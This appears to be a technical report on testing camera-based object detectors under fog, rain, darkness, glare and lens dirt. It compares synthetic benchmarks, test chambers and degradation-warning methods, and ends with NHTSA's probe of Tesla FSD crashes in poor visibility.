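Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested this directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They used pixel-labelling models trained on Cityscapes, and their published list contains 26 combinations of model design and backbone. They tested the models on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 standard effects, and on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They applied the effects only at the middle strength, because earlier work had found the weakest setting too mild and the strongest too severe. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the two tests.

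| Artificial effect | Real ACDC images | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that artificial effects are a reliable substitute for real bad conditions, so researchers don't need to photograph them. They acknowledge that the effects are a poor substitute for real fog and night. The fog and night rows matter more than the average to anyone choosing a monitor for a foggy or dark site.

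Average scores under artificial effects and real conditions can agree even if the individual effects are poor imitations, because a generally better model tends to do better on almost any set of images. Suppose a model's score under each condition is its general quality plus a part specific to that condition. If these two parts vary equally between models and the specific parts are unrelated, scores under any one artificial effect and any one real condition have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging across 15 effects and four real conditions cancels most of the specific parts and raises the correlation to 0.87. A figure of 0.759 could therefore arise from artificial effects that reproduce nothing particular about weather.

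The models' clean scores might have predicted their ACDC scores just as well. The published plots compare ACDC scores with scores under the artificial effects but not with clean scores, so they don't show how much testing with the effects improved the prediction.

The result for night was poor because the standard brightness effect makes pictures lighter, so it bears little resemblance to a street after dark, with its noise, headlights and deep shadows. The fog effect ignores distance, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Surprisingly, results under the frost effect, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost, matched those in real fog much better than results under artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the frost overlay and real fog may look similar to a model. A close correlation may also have little to do with how faithfully an effect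 imitates the weather.

With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. If we treat the models as independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.65 for fog and from about 0.7 to 0.95 for snow, so the difference between the two is probably real. But ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in country and camera, which could weaken any of the correlations.

Even if models' scores in artificial fog correlated perfectly with their scores in real fog, they wouldn't be enough to predict how well a model performs in real fog, because every model could score 20 points lower there. Clean accuracy has the same limitation. Converting artificial-fog scores into real-fog scores requires labelled pictures of real fog, which the artificial test was supposed to make unnecessary.

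These results also concern pixel labelling rather than detection. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 61 detectors under 25 effects, including dim light and fog that varies with distance. Its detector tests used no real bad-weather images, so they can't show whether the same correlations hold for detection.

### Do gains on artificial effects carry over?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give reason to doubt corruption benchmarks when a supplier offers them as evidence that special training has made its model robust. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial effects and several sets of unaltered photographs that differed from ImageNet.

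Effective robustness measures how well a model holds up after removing the advantage that comes from higher clean accuracy. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial effects had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built. Many models did better on artificial effects than expected from their clean accuracy, but no better than expected on the new photographs. Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only method that helped on several test sets of unaltered photographs, and its benefit was small and inconsistent.

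This is consistent with the 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found. They compared raw scores, which include the models' general quality, while Taori and colleagues removed most of the effect of general quality and found little relationship left. A corruption benchmark can therefore identify generally good models and still be a poor guide to whether a particular training method will help in the field.

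However, none of the unaltered image sets that Taori and colleagues used was designed to test fog, rain or darkness. The sets contained new photographs, video frames, everyday objects in unusual settings, and pictures chosen because another model had misclassified them. So training on artificial fog could help in real fog even if it didn't help on any of these sets. Taori and colleagues found that some individual effects, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average of many effects, but models trained on those two effects gained little on the new photographs.

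Michaelis and colleagues tested a training method on both artificial effects and real conditions. They added copies of the training images repainted in the styles of various artists, which discourages a model from relying on fine texture. This raised Faster R-CNN's score on Cityscapes with the 15 artificial effects by 41%, from 12.2 to 17.2. They then trained detectors the same way on BDD100K, the American dashcam collection, and tested them on its real images. The score rose from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. The researchers see this as evidence of a connection between artificial and natural conditions, but the real gains were between 1% and 5%, so a buyer shouldn't expect a large improvement on a benchmark to produce a similar one on the road.

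### Fog and rain chambers

In a chamber, a camera photographs real objects through real water. Cerema's 30-metre chamber, PAVIN, can produce two types of fog, with droplets averaging 2 or 6 thousandths of a millimetre across. Bijelic and colleagues used both types at several densities while instruments continuously measured visibility. Testers can also photograph the same scene before and after the fog, which gives them a fog-free image for comparison that most road images lack.

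Dense fog in a short chamber can reproduce the contrast of a distant object but not its size, unless the tester uses scale models. In the Koschmieder model, the fraction of contrast that remains depends only on distance divided by visibility. A pedestrian 20 m away in fog with 20 m visibility therefore has the same 5% of contrast left as one 200 m away in fog with 200 m visibility. But the nearer pedestrian is ten times as tall in the picture, and detectors find large objects much more easily.

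Rain is harder to reproduce than its settings suggest. According to a page on *Test Sites* from ROADVIEW, a European research project on automated driving in bad weather, PAVIN calculates the average intensity by dividing the flow of water by the area it falls on. The rain that reaches a given spot can differ. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, report measurements by ROADVIEW at PAVIN and at CARISSMA, an outdoor test site in Germany:

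| Site | Rain set (mm/h) | Rain measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

At CARISSMA, a supplier could report that its camera passed a test in rain of 50 mm an hour when the actual rate was only 31 mm an hour. Two sites using the same rain setting could also get different results for the same camera.

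The rain can also vary within one site. Xia and colleagues measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m and found that it varied across the area even at a single setting. They therefore propose describing a test by the rain along the line between sensor and target, including the sizes and speeds of its drops. The rain along their two preferred lines corresponded to natural rain of about 11.5 and 8.3 mm an hour. They also cite a test in which lidar, a laser sensor, detected fewer points on a target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm an hour. The researchers who ran that test attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and the spray pattern.

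Outdoor test sites allow longer distances than indoor ones. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes recordings at CARISSMA with targets 10 to 112 m away. The team also measured rain intensity, drop size, wind and visibility during these recordings. But wind can disturb the spray, and testers have less control over the light than indoors.

A chamber operator also has to show that a test gives the same result when repeated. Segonne and Duthon examined this with a pedestrian detector in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*. They explain that certification laboratories must measure repeatability and uncertainty, which a purely computed test doesn't require. But a precise result for two dummies may not hold for pedestrians in general, because repeating a test doesn't make it more varied.

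### Real cameras under controlled light

Computed effects alter a finished picture, so they leave out how the camera responds to poor light. To include that response, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built a laboratory rig for *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in an otherwise dark room and photographed them with a real camera. They turned two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the shutter speed, lens opening and sensor sensitivity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures.

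Automatic exposure, which most cameras use by default, caused large losses. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models:

| Model | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 89.0 |
| DINOv2-b | 93.6 | 74.5 | 92.2 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 94.3 | 66.3 | 92.7 |
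| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 94.2 |

The best manual setting restored most of the accuracy, so photographing a screen wasn't the main cause of the loss. The researchers chose that setting by its results on the test pictures, so it looks slightly better than it would in use. Camera makers design automatic exposure to produce pictures that people like, but some of the pictures that the models classified best looked too pale to a human. A supplier might therefore improve a monitor in difficult light by changing the camera's settings, without retraining the model.

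Clean scores only partly predicted the ranking. OpenCLIP-b beat DINOv2-b by 0.7 points on the original photographs but trailed it by 8.2 points with automatic exposure.

Baek and colleagues also found direct evidence that training for computed effects may not help with real ones. Adding two strong kinds of artificial alteration to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on the standard corruption benchmark from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on the camera pictures from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on pictures from the rig, without the artificial alterations, raised accuracy on the camera pictures to 55.8%. But those training pictures came from the same camera and screen as the test pictures, so the gain may be smaller with other equipment.

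A glowing screen in a dark room has no depth or movement, and light doesn't fall on it as it would on a pedestrian. The researchers acknowledge these limits, and their later test set uses printed photographs under six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Neither version includes a low sun shining into the lens. Japan's Jtown test site can imitate sunlight, street lighting, rain and fog, so it could help fill the gap in glare measurements.

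### Dirty lenses

Tests for dirt need a different design because dirt on a lens stays in one place while the scene moves behind it. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of pictures from cameras around a car, distinguishes opaque dirt, such as mud and dust, from transparent dirt, such as water and ice. However, water can also make parts of a picture opaque. Cameras on the outside of a car are more exposed than those behind the windscreen, where wipers can clear the glass.

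The most direct test uses two cameras side by side. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) describes a set-up in which researchers dripped water on one lens and kept the other clean. Both cameras record the same moment, so the same cars and pedestrians appear in both pictures, which can't be arranged by driving down the same street on another day. The two views differ slightly, and the tester should swap the cameras in case one is better.

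The position of the dirt matters as much as the amount. A patch of mud covering 10% of the picture may do no harm over the sky but hide every pedestrian at a crossing. *TiledSoilingNet* therefore divides the picture into tiles and measures how much of each tile the dirt covers. A useful test would report the monitor's recall separately for objects in the dirty and clean parts of the picture.

Researchers can also add artificial dirt to clean pictures. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) generates the dirt with a neural network, which produces many more patterns than a person could make by hand. The network learns from examples of real dirt, so it may not produce kinds missing from those examples, such as dried salt or a spider's web. Neither method shows how quickly a camera gets dirty in use or how long it stays dirty.

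### Measuring the camera alone

Engineers can also test a camera without any detection model. IEEE 2020-2024, a standard for the image quality of vehicle cameras, includes two measures of contrast. Contrast transfer accuracy measures how faithfully the camera reproduces a known difference in brightness between two test patches. The contrast signal-to-noise ratio is the recorded difference divided by its random variation. If two patches differ by 20 brightness steps in the image and that difference typically varies by 5, the ratio is 4.

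These measurements suit cameras that work in unusual light. Image Engineering's *Evaluating Image Quality Under Real-World Conditions* (2026) describes a lamp for testing the cameras that watch drivers inside a car, many of which use infrared light. The company, which sells the lamp, argues that tests in visible light alone can't show how an infrared camera will perform. The lamp can also flicker in a controlled way. Other standard measurements cover sharpness, noise, distortion and dynamic range.

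A camera that fails to record the contrast between a pedestrian and the road will limit any model that uses its images, so a buyer can reject it before testing any detectors. But a good camera test result doesn't show that the system will work when there is fog between the camera and the pedestrian, or at night with a model that wasn't trained on night images. General measures of picture quality can also mislead. In the *FogDrive* tests, two common measures failed to predict how well detectors would work on images that software had cleared of fog.

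### Which test for which purpose?

| Test | What the tester controls | What it leaves out | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard artificial effects | Type and strength of effect | Distance and the camera's reaction | Finding faults cheaply |
| Fog computed from distance | Visibility, with the scene unchanged | Lamps, patchy fog, realistic noise | Showing how losses grow with distance |
| Fog or rain chamber | Fog density, water flow, targets | Long distances and varied scenes | Comparing cameras and models at short range |
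| Camera and screen in a dark room | Exposure and room light | Depth, movement and weather | Finding faults in exposure |
| One dirty and one clean lens | Kind and position of dirt | How often such dirt occurs | Measuring the loss from known dirt |
| Camera measurements | Brightness, wavelength and flicker | The model and the scene | Rejecting unsuitable cameras |

A simulation needn't be very realistic to find faults. If a monitor misses a nearby pedestrian in light artificial fog, the supplier should find out why. The simulation may be to blame, as Pettersen and Zhu suspected when the lightest artificial snow disrupted every detector they tested, but a few real photographs can usually show whether it is. Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the simulation may have left out whatever would cause a failure.

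Comparing models requires more realism, because an unrealistic effect can make the worse model look better. A large lead is good evidence that one model is better if it appears in computer-generated fog, in a test chamber and on a modest set of real images, but a lead of one or two points on a corruption benchmark is not enough.

To estimate performance in the field, a buyer needs labelled images from the site itself or one very like it. Simulation can make collecting them more efficient. If a monitor's recall falls steeply in simulated fog as visibility drops from 300 m to 150 m, the buyer can concentrate on recording real fog in that range. A few hundred varied images from that range will be more informative than thousands taken in thin mist.

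## Can a monitor tell when it can no longer see?

A monitor can detect some obvious faults, such as a covered lens, but published tests don't show that it can reliably estimate how many objects it is missing. If it could, the weak link between accuracy in clean and degraded conditions would matter less, because the monitor could warn its operator or hand over control when conditions became too bad. This function is called a degradation detector, and Tesla, for example, builds one into its cars.

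A missed object leaves nothing in the monitor's output. An empty road and a road with a pedestrian hidden in fog can both produce an empty list of boxes. Degradation detectors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as image sharpness or the confidence scores of the boxes the monitor does draw.

### Confidence scores leave out the misses

Confidence scores would be a convenient warning sign if they fell whenever the monitor began to miss objects. Researchers usually judge these scores by their expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a detector's boxes into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its boxes that are correct:

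ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of boxes in bin m and N is the total number of boxes. If the boxes in one bin have an average confidence of 0.8 but only 70% are correct, that bin has an error of 0.1. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

Mahin and colleagues calculated the ECE of their five detectors in clear weather and at night:

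| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 |

At night, YOLO11m's expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a third, while its mAP50 fell by more than half. ECE counts only the boxes a detector draws. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed object has no confidence score. Mahin and colleagues take the YOLO detectors' low ECE as a sign that their confidence stays reliable in bad weather. That may be true of the boxes they draw, but ECE doesn't measure how many objects they miss.

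Suppose 100 pedestrians pass a camera by day. The monitor draws 80 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 72 of them are correct. Another 100 pass at night, and it draws only 20 boxes with the same confidence, of which 18 are correct. In both cases 90% of the boxes are correct, which matches the confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But recall falls from 72% by day to 18% at night.

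Many low-confidence boxes can also make ECE misleadingly low. If most boxes have a confidence of 0.01 and nearly all of them are wrong, confidence and accuracy are both close to zero, so the calibration error is small. For this reason, *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (Conde, Lopes and Premebida, 2023) leaves out boxes with a confidence below 0.1. Mahin and colleagues don't report a cut-off.

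Conde and colleagues also proposed measures that count misses. One adds up the squared difference between each box's confidence and the right answer, which is 1 for a real object and 0 for a false detection. It then adds 1 for every missed object, as if the detector had given it zero confidence. For the pedestrians above, this measure rises from 35 by day to 84 at night.

The researchers compared the measures on a YOLOv5 detector, using images with increasing amounts of artificial noise and blur. As the images got worse, the ordinary calibration error (ECE) rose slightly and then fell, while the new measures kept rising and almost doubled on one of the two datasets. All these measures require labels, so a tester can use them but a monitor in service can't.

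Recalibrating the scores doesn't recover missed objects either. Conde and colleagues replaced each box's score with the fraction of similarly scored boxes that were correct in labelled data. On clean images, this improved the ordinary calibration error but not the measures that count missed objects. On the most degraded images, it improved none of the measures.

Software can catch some of a detector's false boxes. Ngu and colleagues learned rules for recognising likely errors, for example that a pedestrian's box shouldn't overlap a vehicle's. On one of their sets of simulated bad weather, discarding the suspect boxes raised the precision of the detector trained in clear conditions from 0.35 to 0.62, while recall fell from 0.27 to 0.25. A monitor with these rules would raise far fewer false alarms in such weather but still miss three-quarters of the objects.

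*Failing to Learn* (2017) noted that little work had gone into finding misses automatically, although detectors at the time produced many more misses than false detections. Test drivers notice false detections more easily than misses, because the car brakes or swerves for something that isn't there.

### Checking the image

A degradation detector can also measure the image directly, without using the monitor's output. Saturated pixels suggest glare, and low average brightness suggests darkness. Fog, blur and dirt reduce the differences between neighbouring pixels. These calculations take little enough computation to run on every frame.

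Deciding which values mean trouble is harder. A picture of a blank wall has little detail even on a clear day, and a picture of a street at night can be sharp and high-contrast with a pedestrian in its darkest part. The picture quality needed also depends on the task, since a picture too hazy for finding distant smoke may be good enough for finding a truck at a nearby gate.

For a fixed camera, software can compare each frame with earlier ones. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026, *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*) tested a method that keeps the average brightness and detail of the last 12 frames it accepted as clean. It reports a covered lens if detail falls below 45% of that average and brightness changes moderately. It also reports a very large jump in brightness, which may mean that the scene itself has changed. The method leaves frames that set off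 an alarm out of the average, so it doesn't start treating a lens that stays covered as clean.

The researchers added artificial faults to short video clips and compared their method with simpler checks. The table shows how often each one raised an alarm:

| Method | Covered lens | Replaced scene | Clean clip | Change of lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from a clean frame | 99% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
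| Loss of detail only | 96% | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| Combined method | 94% | 49% | 4% | 10% |

The last two columns show false alarms. Comparing whole frames catches nearly every fault but also raises a false alarm whenever someone switches on a lamp. For covered lenses alone, the simple check for lost detail did at least as well as the combined method.

The combined method did much worse on UHCTD, a public collection of surveillance video with artificially covered, defocused and moved views. Across 4.5 million frames from two cameras, it raised an alarm on 2% to 3% of the altered frames and 4% to 5% of the normal ones. Most of the faults were kinds that Ma and colleagues don't claim to detect, such as a moved camera. The method detected 41% of the 22 events within its scope.

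A neural network did better, but only on the camera it was trained on. On later days from that camera, it found 89% of the altered frames, with false alarms on about 5% of normal frames. On the second camera, every setting that found any altered frames exceeded that false alarm rate. A buyer should therefore ask for results from cameras that the supplier didn't use for tuning, and expect to calibrate the check at each site.

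Other networks detect dirt on the lens. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained several to label each pixel as clear, transparent dirt, semi-transparent dirt or opaque dirt. The best labelled 94% of pixels correctly. They used the 5,000 public soiling images from WoodScape and found that its standard split put frames from the same short sequence in both the training and test sets, so they made a new split to prevent this.

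Even the 94% is hard to interpret, because many of the labels were wrong or inconsistent. The researchers found plain errors in 685 images and inconsistent use of the two transparent classes in about 1,375. They didn't correct the test images.

A fault classifier gives one or more labels to the whole image instead. In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers to recognise bad weather, lenses blocked by dirt, ice or condensation, and defects in the image sensor. The two best were about 97% accurate and took roughly 10 milliseconds per image. In a separate road test, a detector's mean average precision fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken lens and to 0.28 when a leaf covered part of the lens.

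These faults matter, and a classifier can recognise many of them, but Wan and colleagues don't report whether it would have given a warning in the road test. At one image a second, a 3% error rate would mean about 2,600 misclassified images a day, so a practical system would need to wait for several bad frames in a row before giving a warning.

### Unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

Another approach is to check whether an image resembles the training data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to do this. Some methods treat low confidence, or uncertainty across a group of models, as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Others use features, the numbers that a network computes before its answer. Software can record the usual range of these features on the training images and flag any new image whose features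 fall far outside it.

Such a check detects unfamiliar images, but an operator wants to know how much worse the monitor is performing. Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors without images of fog or night, so an ideal check would flag both. Yet fog barely lowered the detectors' average scores, while darkness cut them by half or more. The fog warnings wouldn't all have been false, since the detectors did get worse at finding people in fog, but an operator couldn't have told the mild problem from the severe one.

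Measuring how unfamiliar the images are doesn't solve this. Ngu and colleagues compared the features of their training and test images using a measure called the Fréchet Inception Distance. They describe the fog training set as especially far from the test images, with a distance of 73.3. But in two of the three tests, the detector trained on fog scored almost as well as those trained on other bad weather.

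Monitors also make mistakes on familiar images. On clear daytime pictures of the same kind as its training images, YOLO11m missed 45% of the labelled people. A check for unfamiliar images would be unlikely to flag most of those pictures. Such a check is more useful for choosing which images people should label next than for deciding when to trust a monitor.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

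Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled images. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) explains that a detector's recall can be calculated from the number of detections, their precision and the number of misses, and that only the number of misses is unknown. To estimate that number, a person checks samples from the places where the detector reported nothing until they have found a set number of objects.

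Suppose a monitor has drawn 900 boxes, of which 90% are correct, and rejected 10,000 other candidate regions. If a person has to check 500 of the rejected regions to find 10 objects, about 2% of all the rejected regions contain one. That implies the monitor missed about 200 objects and found 810 of about 1,010, a recall of about 80%. Checking this way takes much less work than labelling everything, but it still needs a person, and a person can't find objects that are invisible in the image.

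Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed for classifiers, removes the person. It uses labelled clean images to find the confidence that separates the right share of answers:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the labelled clean images.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of clean images scoring above it equals that accuracy.
3. Count the share of unlabelled new images that score above the same threshold, and report this as the estimated accuracy.

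If a classifier is right on 92% of clean images and 92% of all clean images score above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 64% of the foggy images score above 0.7, the estimated accuracy in fog is 64%.

After calibration on clean images, the estimates for ImageNet were off by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average, both on artificially degraded pictures and on several sets of new pictures. The errors grew to 7 to 20 points when familiar classes included new kinds of object, such as a breed of dog missing from the training pictures. A monitor could have the same problem with a new type of vehicle.

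Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of change without further assumptions. Suppose a smoke camera starts to record more pale plumes than usual. The cause may be more fires or more mist that looks like smoke. The unlabelled images could be identical either way, but a monitor that raises an alarm for every plume would be mostly right if the plumes were smoke and mostly wrong if they were mist.

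Another method uses the agreement between models, the share of images on which two models give the same answer. Across models, clean and degraded accuracy often lie on a line when both are plotted on the probit scale. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when this happens, clean and degraded agreement lie on almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can fit the line to the agreement of many pairs of neural networks, then use it to predict a model's degraded accuracy from its clean accuracy.

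On small photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an offset of −0.239, and the accuracy line had a slope of 0.834 and an offset of −0.228. For a model with 95% clean accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88% accuracy in fog, and the accuracy line predicts 87%.

The method worked less well for wildlife cameras. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, the agreement line would forecast 60%, compared with 71% from the accuracy line. The tester would have some warning, though, because the agreement points were also widely scattered (R² was 0.42, compared with 0.996 for fog). Few other methods offer such a check on their own assumptions.

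Both methods were designed for classifiers. For detectors, *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally deletes. If many confident candidates surround a confident final box, the detection is probably correct. If a low-confidence final box closely matches the combined outline of its deleted candidates, the detector has probably placed boxes repeatedly where there is no object. The researchers score both patterns, then use labelled images with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar effects to fit a formula that predicts mean average precision from the scores.

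The researchers tested the formula on image collections they had left out when fitting it. Its typical error, averaged over four detectors and two ways of altering the images used for fitting, was 4.6 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians. Average thresholded confidence, adapted to detectors, had errors of 9.2 points for vehicles and 6.6 for pedestrians. These errors are large, given that the scores mostly ran from near 0 to 40. For one detector, the error in estimating mAP50 was 10 points. When the researchers fitted the formula separately at each strength of artificial damage, the error grew as the damage got stronger.

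The test collections included low-light pictures, but Yoo and colleagues don't report separately how well the formula works in real fog, rain or darkness. It also predicts an average over a set of 250 images, so it can't show whether the monitor missed someone in the current frame. Both scores come from the detector's boxes, so they offer little evidence when it proposes almost none, as might happen in thick fog or on an empty road.

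### Second sensors and known objects

A second sensor can reveal misses directly if it detects objects that the main camera doesn't. In the Californian daytime fog, for example, detectors found many pedestrians with the thermal cameras and hardly any with the ordinary one, so comparing the two would have given plenty of evidence of a failure.

Single disagreements mean little, however, because two working cameras disagree all the time. Wan and colleagues ran a YOLOv8 detector on paired colour and thermal images from a roadside platform. These are its average recall scores for pedestrians:

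| Camera | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 46% | 38% |
| Thermal | 33% | 32% |
| Both combined | 50% | 45% |

If the combined figure is roughly the share of pedestrians found by at least one camera, then about 17 in every 100 were found only by the colour camera by day and about 4 only by the thermal camera, compared with about 14 and 8 at night. The doubling of thermal-only detections is the useful sign, but a system would need to observe many pedestrians to notice it. Wan and colleagues combined the cameras to find more people and didn't test whether disagreement between them could serve as a warning.

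Two sensors can also fail together. Thermal contrast drops sharply in very dense fog, and a storm can cover both lenses with water. When both sensors fail, the lack of any detection on a road is very weak evidence that the road is empty.

A fixed camera has another option, which is to look for objects that should always be there. Suppose a dark sign stands 100 m from the camera in front of a pale wall. If it keeps a share t of its clear-day contrast, the Koschmieder model gives the visibility as

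V = 3d / ln(1/t)

where d is the distance to the sign. If the sign keeps 22% of its contrast, visibility is about 200 m. An operator who has tested the monitor at different visibilities can then set a limit at which it should give a warning. Several signs at different distances would cover a wider range of fog, and at night the operator could use lamps, though these need a separate calibration.

Known objects also solve a problem with references that update themselves. Suppose fog removes 1% of the remaining detail between one frame and the next. A 12-frame reference like the one Ma and colleagues use would lose detail along with the image. Each new frame would still have about 94% of the reference's detail, far above the 45% limit, even after almost all the original detail had gone. To detect slow fog or a gradual build-up of dirt, the software needs to compare the image with a stored clear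 view from a similar time of day.

The most direct check is to send a known object past the camera, which tests the whole system from the lens to the alarm. If a guard walks along a fence ten times a night and the monitor reports only six, the operator knows it missed four without labelling any video. However, ten walks can reveal only a serious failure, and the guard may be easier to detect than an intruder who is trying to hide.

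### Is the warning early enough?

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late to act on. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to take over from an automated system. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 140 m in that time. If the monitor can detect a stopped vehicle only 60 m ahead in fog, a warning given as the car enters the fog comes at least 80 m too late, unless the car slows by itself.

Waiting for several bad frames in a row reduces false warnings but adds to the delay. Ma and colleagues found that their method usually reacted in the first frame of a sudden fault and took at most 10 frames, counting only the 103 faults it detected. At ten frames a second, 10 frames take one second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m. A smoke camera that takes one picture a minute would need ten minutes.

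The time available to respond depends on the cause. Dirt can build up over days, which leaves time to clean the lens, and fog often thickens slowly enough for an operator to send a guard before the monitor fails. But glare can blind a camera as soon as a car turns a corner or leaves a tunnel. Software that reacts only after the image deteriorates will always be late in such cases, so it can instead calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location and slow the car before the turn.

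### Testing a degradation detector

A test should define degradation by the monitor's performance, because a monitor can still work well enough on a picture that looks bad. For instance, the operator might count the monitor as degraded whenever it finds fewer than 80% of pedestrians within 50 m. The tester then needs labelled recordings that show when each such episode began and ended.

Three results matter most and need to be read together: how many episodes the degradation detector missed, how often it gave a false warning and how long it took to react. For example, if it gave a warning in 36 of 40 episodes, but 10 of those warnings came too late to act on, it detected 90% of the episodes but gave a useful warning in only 65%.

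False warnings, like false alarms, are easier to judge per day than as a share of frames. Ma and colleagues recorded none in about nine hours of normal video. They calculated that this rules out only rates above 0.33 an hour, so the method could still give up to eight false warnings a day.

They also recommend reporting results separately for each type of fault, recording whether it was day or night, and testing on cameras that were not used for tuning. Someone has to review every recording counted as normal from start to finish, because a tester who assumes the camera was fine whenever the degradation detector raised no alert will count every missed episode as a success.

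The most informative figure for an operator is the monitor's miss rate while no warning is active. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians pass during a winter and the monitor misses 200 of them. Warnings are active when 300 of the pedestrians pass, and 150 of the misses fall in those periods. The monitor therefore misses 50 of the other 700, or 7%, compared with 20% overall. If the warnings came at random but covered the same number of pedestrians, the figure would stay at about 20%, so the gap between 20% and 7% measures how much the warnings help. The operator must weigh that benefit against the need for someone else to watch for the 300 pedestrians who pass during warnings.

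## What happens to deployed monitors when visibility is poor?

Deployed monitors fail in glare, fog and darkness, sometimes without warning, but few field records show how often. The best evidence comes from cars, because police write reports on crashes and a regulator can demand a manufacturer's files. The records for fixed cameras are much weaker.

### Tesla's camera-only system

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a degradation detector to alert the driver.

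On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system copes with poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

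By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA then upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, such an upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. The upgrade is not yet a finding that the cars are defective.

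NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's files also showed further crashes in similar conditions, where the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, a combination of failures that a degradation detector is meant to prevent.

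The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began to develop an update to the degradation detector the next day. Tesla estimates that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned about the updated version as well as the original, and is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

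### Tesla's position

Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If this means the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, it could help, because image processing can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. But raw readings contain no detail from saturated pixels, and they can't restore light that dust or fog has blocked. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

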